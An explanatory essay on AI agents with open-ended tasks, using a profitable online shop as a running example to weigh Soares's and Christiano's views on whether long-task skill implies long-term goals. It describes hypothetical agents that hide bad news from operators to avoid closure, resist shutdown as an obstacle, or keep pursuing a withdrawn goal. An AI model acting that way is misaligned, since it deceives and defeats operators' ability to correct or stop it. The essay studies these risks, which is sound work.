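# AI agents with indefinite tasks: when doing the job well means pursuing a long-term goal

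## Tasks without an end date, and the difference between skill and goals

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks. It can search the web, run code, send emails or place orders, and it chooses each step based on the results of the last. Many agents do tasks with a clear end, but companies and researchers now also give them work with no end date, such as running a shop, advancing a research programme or keeping an online service available. Such work raises the old AI safety question of whether a machine can be skilled at long tasks without having long-term goals of its own. Safety researchers care because a system with a lasting goal could have reason to resist anyone who tries to change it or switch it off.

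### How an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with a request, for example to look up yesterday's sales. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, having once gathered 211 definitions from other people, settled on one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

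A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, and a long job soon produces more than that, so the agent's memory has to be stored outside the model. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* has three separate parts: the harness, a sandbox in which the model runs code and edits files, and a log of everything that has happened. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

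Zhang (2026), in *Deep Researcher Agent*, built a much leaner system for running machine-learning experiments day and night. Its agent works from at most 5,000 characters of memory. Up to 3,000 hold a project brief, which a human writes and the agent cannot edit. The other 2,000 hold a log of results and recent decisions, which the agent maintains, dropping old entries. The lead agent starts a new conversation with each cycle of experiments. On day 30 the brief was unchanged from day 1, at 2,847 characters, and the log had levelled off just under its limit.

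A page of instructions and a page of notes last through such a month, and each new call to the model reads them and acts on them. A lasting aim in an agent like this could lie in the dispositions that training gave the model or in the text it reads on each call, and the two may not agree.

An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that assigns its work and can change or end that work. Its *mandate* is the objective, powers and limits that the operator gives it. Willison's note *Project Vend* describes a small real example, an experiment in which Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of an office vending machine. The objective was to generate profits by stocking popular products. The powers included web search, a notes tool and a channel for talking to customers. The limits were that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and was not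 to order far more than the machine could hold. The mandate set no point at which the work would be complete.

### Bounded and indefinite tasks

A *bounded task* has a stated finish, deadline or budget, after which the agent stops. An *indefinite task* has no completion condition or end date. Both kinds occur in the same lines of work, and agents often use much the same tools for both.

One bounded business task was the merchandise contest that the organisers of AI Village set in 2025. Their project gives models from several companies a computer each and an open-ended goal, which the organisers replace every one to four weeks. The agents opened competing online stores, Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, and all the agents moved on to the next goal. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is closer to an indefinite task. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San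 Francisco*, the owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and vendors, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports. The owners probably want Luna to keep turning a profit, since few people open a shop to do so only once, and a shop that is making money when its lease ends has good reason to sign another.

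Research offers cleaner examples, because the instructions are there to read. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) gives a sample command that tells the agent to keep working until its code is accurate to 0.1% across the whole range of parameters, for at most 20 iterations, and to report "DONE". In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), the bound is a budget. Each time a new session starts, the prompt states how many experiments remain and tells the agent to stop after that, while an outside script counts the results and refuses to launch further sessions once the budget is spent. (A session already under way can overshoot.)

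In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that were inventing new statistical models to "Run until manually stopped. Always keep going." If an agent stopped anyway, the harness sent it "Continue." The researchers stopped the runs when they had seen enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. Zhang's main loop similarly repeats "while not terminated", and it ran for more than 30 days across four research projects.

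The usual tests of agents in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, are bounded. The tester breaks one thing, gives the agent an incident to resolve and ends the exercise when the agent submits an answer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that real operations are nothing like this. In its benchmark, about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with about six active at any moment. A harness wakes the agent every two minutes and shows it all the alerts so far, but nobody tells it when a fault begins. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, whereas the paper cites success rates of up to 78.5% at mitigating faults on SREGym, a single-incident benchmark. The two figures are on different scales, and the *SRE-Marathon* schedule is deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operations, so the gap does not isolate the effect of continuous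 work. Each run also ends after a nominal 90 minutes, while the job it imitates has no end. Commercial products already take on that job, including an "always-available operations teammate" sold by the cloud company AWS (2026).

A task's length is separate from whether it has a defined end. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines a long-horizon task by how many decisions or actions it requires in sequence, and many such tasks are bounded. Anthropic's agents took roughly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and they worked until it met all its success criteria. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated start-up for 500 days. An indefinite task may last only an afternoon if the operator changes their mind and stops it.

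Willison's one-line definition leaves out indefinite tasks, because he reads "to achieve a goal" as implying that the loop has a stopping condition. An agent told to run until someone stops it still runs in a loop with tools, but nothing in the task determines when it stops; the operator decides.

Computer scientists have drawn a similar distinction. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) separates achievement goals, which an agent discards once it has achieved them, from maintenance goals, which it must preserve over time, even after a first success. The example is a thermostat. Its task is indefinite, but nobody worries about it pursuing long-term goals, presumably because it doesn't plan ahead.

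Some maintenance requires looking ahead. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) calls a maintenance goal reactive if the agent acts only after the condition has failed, like a Mars robot that goes to refuel once its tank drops below a threshold. It calls the goal proactive if the agent avoids situations in which the condition would fail. A shopkeeper who wants to stay in business has to be proactive, because winter stock ordered after a bad December comes too late for that month's sales.

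Indefinite tasks don't fit these older categories perfectly. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the goals that an agent never completes are constraints, such as a self-driving car's duty to avoid collisions, while goals with a specific target drive the agent's activity. The goal of keeping a shop profitable is never complete, but it also drives nearly everything the agent does.

### Skill without the goal

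*Task competence* is the ability to complete an assigned task successfully, whatever the agent itself values. A *long-term goal* is a lasting aim that guides an agent's choices about the distant future, whether or not anyone still asks for it. People often have the competence without the goal. A contractor who cares nothing for bridges, and may just want the fee, can still spend ten years building one well, ordering steel years in advance and handling delays and lawsuits. By analogy, an AI agent could plan and carry out very long tasks without having any aim beyond them.

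Some present-day behaviour fits the analogy. Anthropic's research tutorial warns of "agentic laziness", in which a model finishes part of a long task and then stops with an excuse. The remedy is a loop that sends the model back to check whether it has finished. Singh and colleagues needed their automatic "Continue." message for much the same purpose. In these systems, part of the persistence comes from the harness, but this is evidence about particular models in early 2026 and may not hold for stronger ones.

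The analogy of the contractor and the bridge fits indefinite tasks less well, because a bridge gets finished. An onlooker can learn something from what the contractor does after it opens. If the contractor keeps coming back, unpaid, to inspect the bolts, then the bridge had become a goal. An indefinite task has no point of completion, so an agent that is merely doing its job and one that has adopted the outcome as a lasting goal can look alike for as long as the job lasts.

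The definition of a long-term goal is also hard to apply to an agent with an indefinite job, because the agent may meet only one of its two parts. The first part is that the aim guides choices about the distant future. Doing an indefinite job well appears to require at least some of this, since a good manager considers how today's price will affect next year's customers. The second part is that the agent pursues the aim "whether or not anyone still asks for it", which the job itself doesn't require or rule out. People who disagree about agents with indefinite tasks often disagree about which part matters.

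### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion clears if one asks separately:

1. What does the operator tell the agent to pursue?
2. What would the agent pursue if nobody told it to any longer?
3. How does the agent regard an order to stop?

The mandate answers the first question, and anyone with access to the prompt can read it. But it does not guarantee that the agent will pursue the goal it contains. In AI Village, the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time and worked on spreadsheets instead. The organisers call their project an existence proof, with only one running copy of each model, and they had not seen the same failure in the later GPT-5.2. The project still shows that an agent can pursue a different objective from the one it was assigned, though in this case the different objective was rather harmless.

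Good performance on the job is weak evidence of what an agent would do without the assignment, because that situation may never arise during the job. It is also weak evidence of the agent's attitude to an order to stop. Zhang's system has a file through which a human can issue instructions that take priority over everything else at the start of each cycle. Human directives arrived about once every three to five days, mostly to change direction. Such a channel gives the operator a way to redirect the agent, but whether the agent would welcome the message, ignore it or try to prevent it depends on the agent.

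### The online shop

In the example used throughout, an operator tells an agent to "keep this online shop profitable". The agent sets prices, orders stock, buys advertising, answers customers and keeps notes. It earns $100 a day after costs. The task has no end date, and the operator can stop the agent at any time.

Suppose the task lasted 30 days and earned $100 a day. The agent would have $3,000 of profit ahead of it on the first morning and $100 on the last, and stopping on day 31 would forgo no profit that the task counts. With no end date, stopping on any day forgoes $100 for each later day counted, or $36,500 over a year. The mandate doesn't specify whether the agent counts those days, or whether it treats the forgone profit as a loss to avoid.

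Suppose the operator decides to close the shop. One agent refunds the open orders, shuts the site and stops. A second also closes the shop as ordered but keeps the aim, and in its next job for the same company it keeps steering business towards reopening the shop. A third would have given up the shop as soon as it was told to, but for weeks it had left bad news out of its reports to prevent that order. It worked against its operator even though it had no aim that outlasted the assignment. Until the order came, all three agents had the same mandate and the same $100 a day.

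### The main positions

On one view, an agent that reliably keeps a shop profitable, whatever problems arise, already has a long-term goal in the sense that matters. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Nate Soares, posting as So8res, 2023) makes a similar claim about long tasks in general.

Others hold that running a profitable shop is the operator's goal, and that an agent has no long-term goal of its own if it drops the objective when the operator withdraws it.

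A more practical group proposes splitting the indefinite job into short assignments, each of which expires unless the operator renews it, so that no agent ever has an open-ended assignment.

Sceptics of that proposal expect the market to undo it, because a rival who lets an agent run without interruption may simply earn more.

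## The view that a lasting task is already a long-term goal

In November 2023, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, argued that as AI gets better at long tasks, it will also act more as if it wants things. He was replying to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares answered that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts were related.

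### From obstacles to wanting

A long task in the real world runs into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that drifted towards a new target at each one would rarely reach its original target, so a reliable agent has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way round it and return to the same target each time. Soares calls this *wanting* "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the AI brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He is describing only outward behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine or whether it resembles human desire.

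He illustrates this with a blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals, even if they didn't know how it worked.

Suppose the online shop's main supplier goes bankrupt, then the payment company freezes the shop's account, then a rival halves its prices. An agent that gets back to $100 a day each time wants profit in Soares's sense. An agent that keeps sending orders to the bankrupt supplier doesn't, but it also runs the shop badly. On this view, nobody can build an agent that runs the shop well without wanting profit, because "wanting" just describes what an agent does when it runs the shop well.

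That makes the claim nearly true by definition, as Soares more or less admits. The claim still fits the agents of early 2026, which needed an automatic "Continue." to keep working. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and those agents had little of it because they didn't persist, which is also why they were poor at long tasks.

Steven Byrnes, in a review of So8res's post, found the point obvious but important. An investor may complain that no AI can start and run a company, while a safety researcher may be relieved that AIs don't pursue long-term goals by themselves. Both are reacting to the same limitation, so solving the investor's problem removes the researcher's reason for relief.

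### Wanting something other than the assigned goal

Nothing so far implies that a good shop agent wants profit. Soares's second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument, is that an agent can do well at a target while wanting something else that usually goes along with it. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and the people who resulted wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but humans later invented birth control and used it to have fewer children.

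A shop agent might similarly be aiming for a rising sales figure or a dashboard with no red warnings. In an ordinary month, either aim would keep the shop in profit, and the operator would see no difference.

The second claim does more than the first to erase the distinction between skill and goals. An operator can always stop asking for profit, but if the agent was guided by the sales figure all along, withdrawing the instruction doesn't remove what guides it. Soares expects such an agent to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle, and the person making the attempt as "just another wrench". This prediction is the alarming part of the post, and it depends on the claim with the least support.

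### What changes when the task has no end

Soares was writing about long tasks in general, many of which finish. His argument is stronger for tasks that don't.

Writing the whole plan in advance, so that an agent could run a shop by following it without wanting anything, is impractical because the plan would need too many branches. Suppose the market can do one of three things each week, and the plan needs a response to each. After a year the plan has 3^52 branches, or about 6 × 10^24. Many events also call for fresh thought, so the planner would have to think through every bankruptcy that might happen in order to be ready for the one that does. The only compact plan contains an instruction like "see what happens and work out what to do", and somebody or something has to carry out that instruction. A short bounded task may have few enough branches to write down, but an indefinite task has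 no final week at which the plan could end.

An agent can handle some of a lasting task with fixed rules. A shop can run for quite a while on "reorder when stock falls below ten", just as a chess player can get some way with "capture towards the centre". The rules fail when something new happens, which becomes more likely the longer the shop is open.

The agent also has to be more reliable if the operator wants the shop to last longer. Suppose the shop meets one serious obstacle a month and the agent overcomes 99% of them. It has an 89% chance of getting through one year and a 30% chance of getting through ten. To have an 89% chance over ten years, it must overcome 99.9% of them, which means handling rarer and stranger obstacles.

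Success doesn't end the shop agent's effort either. Unlike the bridge-builder, the agent keeps returning to the same target for as long as it works. If wanting means steadily steering towards one outcome, few jobs, if any, seem to involve more of it.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent with no end date also has a lasting use for money, access and its own continued operation. These help with nearly any goal, which is the basis of an older argument called *instrumental convergence*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues as means. He argues that some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

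The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such aims "drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to stop anyone from adding checkers to its goal, because it would then play less chess. And it has a reason to acquire computing power and money for chess tutors, because both would help it win. Nobody needs to program any of these aims into it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condenses the argument about being turned off into a single sentence.

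Suppose the shop agent values profit the way the robot values winning. In a 30-day task, its reason to keep itself running shrinks along with the profit still to come. With no end date, the agent can have as much profit ahead of it on day 1,000 as on day 1. The end date affects investment in a similar way. Omohundro points out that an improvement in efficiency takes resources once and brings benefits for as long as the system lasts. Software that costs $500 and saves $2 a day would lose the shop $440 over a 30-day task. With no end date, it pays for itself in 250 days and adds to profit after that.

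Bostrom notes that software can easily copy itself or move to another machine, so the agent may care more about keeping its goal than about keeping any one copy of itself running. A shop agent's sessions end all the time. It might not object if the operator switched to a newer model with the same instructions, but it might resist if the operator changed "keep this shop profitable" to "sell everything at cost".

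Bostrom also limits the argument. He says gathering resources often isn't worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to get them, or that compete with others of similar power. A small online shop with many rivals fits both descriptions. Its agent has good reason to keep a cash reserve and a second supplier, but not to buy the postal service.

Giving a task an end greatly weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth much less than the one before, so even a small penalty for checking would soon make the agent stop. The shop, by contrast, brings in the same $100 on its thousandth day as on its first.

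Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals applies only to final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. The argument applies in full to an agent whose final goal is shop profit. But if the agent's final goal is to do what the operator currently wants, profit is a subgoal, and the agent has no reason to defend it after the operator changes their mind. Instrumental convergence describes what follows from a final goal, so it can't be used to determine which final goal an agent has.

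Bostrom's other thesis in the same paper doesn't settle the question either. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This separates skill from any *particular* goal, though people sometimes cite it to show that skill and goals are separate altogether. Soares can accept the thesis, since his second claim is that a skilled agent may want something unexpected, but he doubts that an agent could be skilled at long tasks and want nothing.

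### The system as a whole

Someone might object that the language model may be indifferent to what happens after each call. No single conversation in Zhang's research system lasted the month, so it is not obvious where a month-long desire could have existed.

One answer is that the loop had the long-term goal. The model alone may be nothing more than a good answerer of questions, but the system made up of the model, the brief, the notes and the harness pushed the same research forward all month. Soares's definition doesn't depend on what is inside a system, so the larger system can want something even if none of its parts do. For example, a trading firm can want money even though the calculators it uses to get it don't.

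Bostrom similarly suggests that, for software that can swap memories and duplicate itself, it may sometimes make more sense to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A thousand short sessions that run a shop from the same brief could then count as one agent with one lasting aim.

If this is right, a developer can't show that a shop system is safe by testing only the model. The system can also become more persistent without any change to the model. Better notes stop it from repeating a failed approach, and a better harness retries when a tool breaks.

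The argument has an awkward consequence for its defenders, because somebody can edit a want that is written in a text file. Paul Christiano made a similar point when he replied to Soares that a different prompt gives the system a different want. The larger system is worrying mainly if some part of it interferes with editing, and that part needn't be the model. Without meaning to block edits, a programmer could spend an afternoon building a harness that backs up the brief and restores it whenever the file changes, as a precaution against data corruption. The harness would undo the operator's edits too, and the shop would carry on as before.

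### The chess program that doesn't mind if you leave

Soares had offered chess as a mild case of wanting, since a good program steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Commenters on his post objected that the program does nothing to stop you if you tip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves. So either the program wants to win, and wanting in this sense tells us little about how an AI will behave in the world, or it doesn't, and a machine can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything.

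Part of the answer is that an ordinary chess program only receives positions and returns moves, so it cannot learn that there is a table. A language model, by contrast, was trained on text about tables and off switches.

The objectors also have a different task in mind, since their program plays one game while Omohundro's robot has to win as many games as possible. The robot's task is indefinite, and an upturned board is a setback to it. The shop agent's task is indefinite too. Its job includes keeping the website up, the accounts open and the bills paid, so an agent that did not aim to keep the shop running would fail the first time a hosting bill went unpaid.

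An indefinite task therefore answers the objection for most disruptions, but a narrower version remains. An agent could treat the operator's order to close as the end of its task, with nothing left to pursue afterward, much as a chess program treats the end of a game. How well the agent pays its hosting bills doesn't show whether it will treat the order this way.

### Planning without acting

An *oracle* is an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. Suppose one produced the design for a fusion power plant, a guide to buying the materials and a schedule for building it. It would have done much of the hard thinking for a very long task without acting to get the plant built.

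*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disputes how much safety this provides. If you listed every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each was to work, most of the promising ones would involve acquiring resources, usually in ways unfriendly to human values. This would be true even if no agent existed to carry out the plans. The hard part is choosing a plan, and people consult an oracle to have it choose for them.

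An oracle also loses much of its appeal when the task is indefinite. The operator was supposed to be able to ask once and inspect the answer at leisure, but no oracle can provide the complete plan for a shop meant to run indefinitely. It could recommend running an agent, but the operator would then have to worry about that agent. Otherwise the operator has to come back every morning, describe the state of the shop, ask what to do and do it. The operator and oracle then form a loop that steers towards profit, so by the whole-system argument the loop also has profit as a goal.

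However, that loop includes a person who can decide to stop. It is also unclear why asking the oracle a thousand times would make it more attached to the shop than asking once. The objection therefore holds for anyone willing to carry out the steps themselves, though most companies use an agent to avoid that work.

### Everything maximises something

A more technical objection concerns *utility functions*, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off.

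But if a utility function can score whole histories, any behaviour maximises one. For example, one function gives 1 to exactly what the traveller did and 0 to everything else. The traveller maximises that function, and a rock maximises a similar one. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help predict what it will do next.

Soares's definition mostly avoids this objection because it requires the same outcome under different conditions. If you roll a rock down a hill, it doesn't climb back up. The shop agent gets back to $100 a day after the bankruptcy, the frozen account and the price war, so we can reasonably predict how it will respond to a flood in the warehouse.

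The agent's record covers suppliers, payment companies and rivals, so using it to predict how the agent will respond to its operator means assuming that the agent treats an order to close as another obstacle to overcome. An agent can be reliable without treating the order that way. If operators choose to close 1 shop in 100 each year, an agent that overcomes every other obstacle and obeys every closing order still keeps 99 shops in 100 profitable that year. Over fifty years, about 40 shops in 100 would close because the agent obeyed, but that would count against it only if whoever trained or selected it treated an ordered closure as a failure.

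Byrnes suggests how an agent might want its shop to prosper and still close it on request. People pursue ambitious projects and also want to act with integrity, and they can put integrity first when the two conflict. An agent might likewise be stubborn with suppliers and still defer to its operator, because it cares more about being honest and helpful than about profit.

Omohundro was pessimistic about a cruder version of this idea. He imagined designers who gave a self-improving system a revulsion to changing its own code, and predicted that it would build other agents to do the forbidden work. An aversion to one specific act doesn't prevent the system from reaching the same result in other ways. A broad wish to deal honestly with the operator would rule out many more of these workarounds, including the use of other agents. But that wish would have to hold in situations its designers never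 thought of, and an agent that runs a shop indefinitely will eventually encounter some.

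## The view that an assigned, revocable objective is not the agent's own goal

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He agreed that language-model agents already return to a target after a setback, but denied that this is the kind of wanting people disagree about or the kind that makes AI dangerous. He argued that if an agent gets around obstacles to X because it was prompted to get X, then whoever writes the prompt controls what it wants.

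### Changing the question

Christiano proposed a way to distinguish a system that has X as its own goal from one that has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which outcomes. The tester asks the system which action would best achieve X, then which would best achieve Y. If X is the system's own goal, its second answer should be somewhat biased toward X. If the second answer serves Y just as well as the first served X, the system probably has the general skill.

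On Monday the shop's operator might ask the agent for the most profitable prices, and on Tuesday for prices that will empty the warehouse by Friday, whatever the loss. An agent attached to profit would hold back the best stock or find reasons to wait, while an agent that wants whatever its prompt specifies would mark everything down.

Christiano thinks arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants and unable to test for it. He called the step from long tasks to that kind of danger a "sleight of hand". Set out in full, the reasoning he objected to goes roughly like this:

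1. A system that achieves a long task wanted, by definition, to achieve it.
2. An AI that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures that get in its way.
3. So an AI that is good at long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures.

In the first line, "want" means only that the system gets past obstacles to whatever its prompt asks for. In the second, it has to mean that the system has an aim that outlasts the request. Replacing a bankrupt supplier shows that an agent wants profit in the first sense, but doesn't show that it wants profit in the second.

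Christiano also doubted the link between wants and long tasks. Soares had written that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to master such tasks without having more wants. Christiano pointed out that AI systems were already handling longer and longer tasks, and said that people who had expected wants to appear should be changing their minds somewhat. He wanted to see the theory turned into predictions.

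He is still not optimistic, because he expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things. A system that earns high reward in many different training situations may come to want the reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. On his account, the danger grows with competence in general, so an agent that only did short tasks could also pose it.

### Corporations and pie shops

Another commenter argued that a system can reach long-run ends even if the parts doing the work have no long-run goals, and suggested that this is common in corporations. The commenter's AI example was a six-month project in which a human reviews each hour of the agent's actions and rates how well they seem to serve the final objective, giving about a thousand ratings at forty hours a week. The agent learns to do things that the reviewer will think promising, and it may never care about the result at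 the end of the six months.

The drawback is that the reviewer will sometimes mark down a strange move that would have worked. The commenter conceded that an agent trained this way might perform worse than one trained on final results, though it was unclear how much worse.

A critic replied that no corporation works like this. Employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, so people at every level have desires. The commenter accepted that but said these desires needn't be long-term, and that how dangerous a desire is depends a lot on how far ahead it looks. A cashier who wants the manager to be pleased at closing time has little reason to scheme about the next decade.

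In a corporation, though, somebody usually plans for the long term. If a shop's operator reviews prices every afternoon with next year's customers in mind, the agent needs to plan no further ahead than a cashier does. If the operator checks only twice a year, the agent has to do the long-term planning. Companies buy agents largely so that operators can spend less time on such reviews, so the corporation reply works best for the shops that have gained least from automation.

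A different commenter suggested that some human goals, such as wanting food and warmth, hardly change over a lifetime, while many others come and go without any effort to preserve them. The commenter compared these passing goals to an apple-pie business in an idealised, well-functioning economy. The business forms when pies sell for more than the apples and labour cost, and dissolves when they don't. Keeping it afloat never becomes a self-perpetuating goal.

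The shop agent's mandate is almost word for word the same. Many owners close a failing shop without much resistance, which shows that someone can run a business well for years and then give it up. Some firms do resist, for example by lobbying for subsidies when they should close.

Another participant objected that the pie-maker never had pies as a final goal. The pie-maker wants money, status and a family with enough to eat, and those wants persist after the business has gone. This is true of most pie-makers. An agent can give up the shop if profit was a means to another goal, but whether it does so *when told to* depends on what that goal is. An agent that wants to help its operator loses nothing by closing the shop, while one that wants money will close an unprofitable shop without being told but may object to closing a profitable one.

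The commenter wasn't fully persuaded that human wants divide so neatly into means and ends. Elegant moves can feel valuable in themselves to a Go player, but the player's sense of elegance changes with experience if those moves stop winning. The commenter tentatively guessed that AI systems might be more likely to develop wants like these than fixed goals. If so, an agent might care about the shop in some sense and still stop caring once the job ended.

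### Four differences between an assignment and a goal

One participant in the thread complained that nobody had said what it would mean for a capable AI to remain "tool-like", or how anyone would measure it. Another distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one, and said that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the outermost loop. In the shop, the routine that looks for better prices would run inside a larger one that keeps checking what the operator wants.

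A *revocable objective* is an assigned objective that the agent drops when its operator withdraws it. It differs from an unconditional long-term goal in four ways.

| | Revocable objective | Unconditional long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | The operator's current instruction | The agent's own dispositions, whatever first produced them |
| What remains after withdrawal | Only the duties of winding up | The aim itself |
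| How the agent regards withdrawal | As a change in what it should do | As a loss to prevent |
| Conduct outside the job | Unaffected | Bent towards the aim where possible |

Whether an agent's objective comes from its operator or from its training can affect ordinary decisions. Suppose the shop sells 40 phone cases a day at a loss of $1 each, and the operator tells the agent to drop them. Doing so would raise daily profit from $100 to $140 and reduce daily sales by 40 items. An agent guided by its mandate drops the cases. An agent whose training left it with a preference for high sales may look for a reason to keep them, such as customer loyalty. However, many people who started the piano because a parent insisted now play because they love it, so the origin of an aim doesn't settle how firmly an agent holds it.

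After the operator closes the shop, the agent still has to refund open orders, cancel the standing order with the supplier and hand over the accounts. It does these things because the operator would want them done. An agent that steered its next job towards reopening the shop would still be pursuing the old goal. An agent can also keep the goal by accident. If the operator rewrites the prompt but "keep the shop profitable" remains in the agent's notes, the agent will read both in its next session. Either the operator has to clean up the notes, or the agent has to know that new instructions take priority over old notes.

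An agent's attitude to having its objective withdrawn matters even before anyone orders it to stop. An agent with a revocable objective can warn its operator that closing the shop in November means missing the Christmas trade, and then close it as ordered. It doesn't treat the $36,500 that the shop would have earned over the next year as a loss it must prevent. The agent that kept bad news out of its reports did treat withdrawal that way, even though nothing of its aim would have remained afterward. Designing an agent that plans well for profit and has no reason to avoid being stopped is a separate formal problem.

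If profit is only an assignment, it shouldn't affect what the model does outside the job. For example, a shopper might use the same model, in a separate conversation, to find a cheap kettle that the shop sells for $30 and a rival sells for $25. The model would then recommend the rival's. A tester can check this while the shop is still trading, unlike the model's behavior after a closure. The test is informative only if the model knows about the shop while helping the shopper, and a fresh copy without the shop's notes usually wouldn't.

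An agent can meet some of these criteria but not others, so there may be no single answer to whether it has a goal of its own. For safety, what probably matters most is whether the agent accepts having its objective withdrawn. If training had made an agent fond of the shop, that fondness would do little harm as long as the agent closed the shop when asked and was honest until then. An agent whose objective came entirely from its prompt would still be dangerous if it deceived people to keep the prompt in place.

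### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build these models have written parts of this distinction into public descriptions of how they want the models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority. The ranks are, in order, the company's fixed rules, its other system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and defaults that context can override. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if they conflict. The model's past messages and the output of its tools have no authority.

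Under this ranking, an operator who writes "close the shop" cancels the earlier instruction to "keep the shop profitable". A line in the agent's notes that forbids closing wouldn't override the operator, because the model receives its notes as tool output, which ranks below operator instructions.

The "No other objectives" rule in the same edition of the Spec limits the model to goals that follow from the applicable instructions. The model may not adopt other goals, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown, as ends in themselves. A shop agent could pay the hosting bill because the shop needs a website, but it couldn't adopt staying in operation as a goal in itself. OpenAI applies the principle even to its own mission. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own account.

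OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it now wants models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally the same, but that a new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence that it is misaligned. The revised Spec also rules out evading a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work, the workaround Omohundro predicted for a self-improving system.

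Giving an agent more judgment creates the risk that it will decide it knows what the operator *really* wants. Under the revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model can raise consequences that a person has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For example, a shop agent that is certain its operator will regret closing by January can say so, but it still has to close the shop.

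Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach with Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes values that the company hopes Claude will hold as its own. Anthropic considered training a model to care only about conforming to outside directions, but worried that such a model would have no other values to restrain it if it ever stopped conforming. So the company wants Claude to have good character, and also asks it to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down AI. Claude may object openly, but not by lying or sabotage. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between this emphasis on character and OpenAI's rules of action.

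The two approaches agree that the profit of somebody's shop isn't one of the agent's lasting commitments. Anthropic does want Claude to have some lasting commitments, such as honesty, which is supposed to persist when a job ends. The view that an assigned objective isn't the agent's own goal therefore allows the agent to have values, as long as they leave it willing to drop the assignment.

These documents state how developers want their models to behave, but they don't show that the models behave that way. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company observed in Claude during evaluations and internal use.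 Still, a published rule gives outsiders a standard for judging a model. If an agent running a shop hides bad news to keep the shop open, outsiders can tell from the rule that its developer did not intend this.

### Whether the control lasts

One of Soares's defenders in the thread accepted much of Christiano's case, agreeing that an AI that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things. Soares's title linked long tasks to wanting and didn't mention wants that are hidden or beyond control. On this reading, people should first agree that capable agents will want things and then argue about whether anyone can see and steer those wants.

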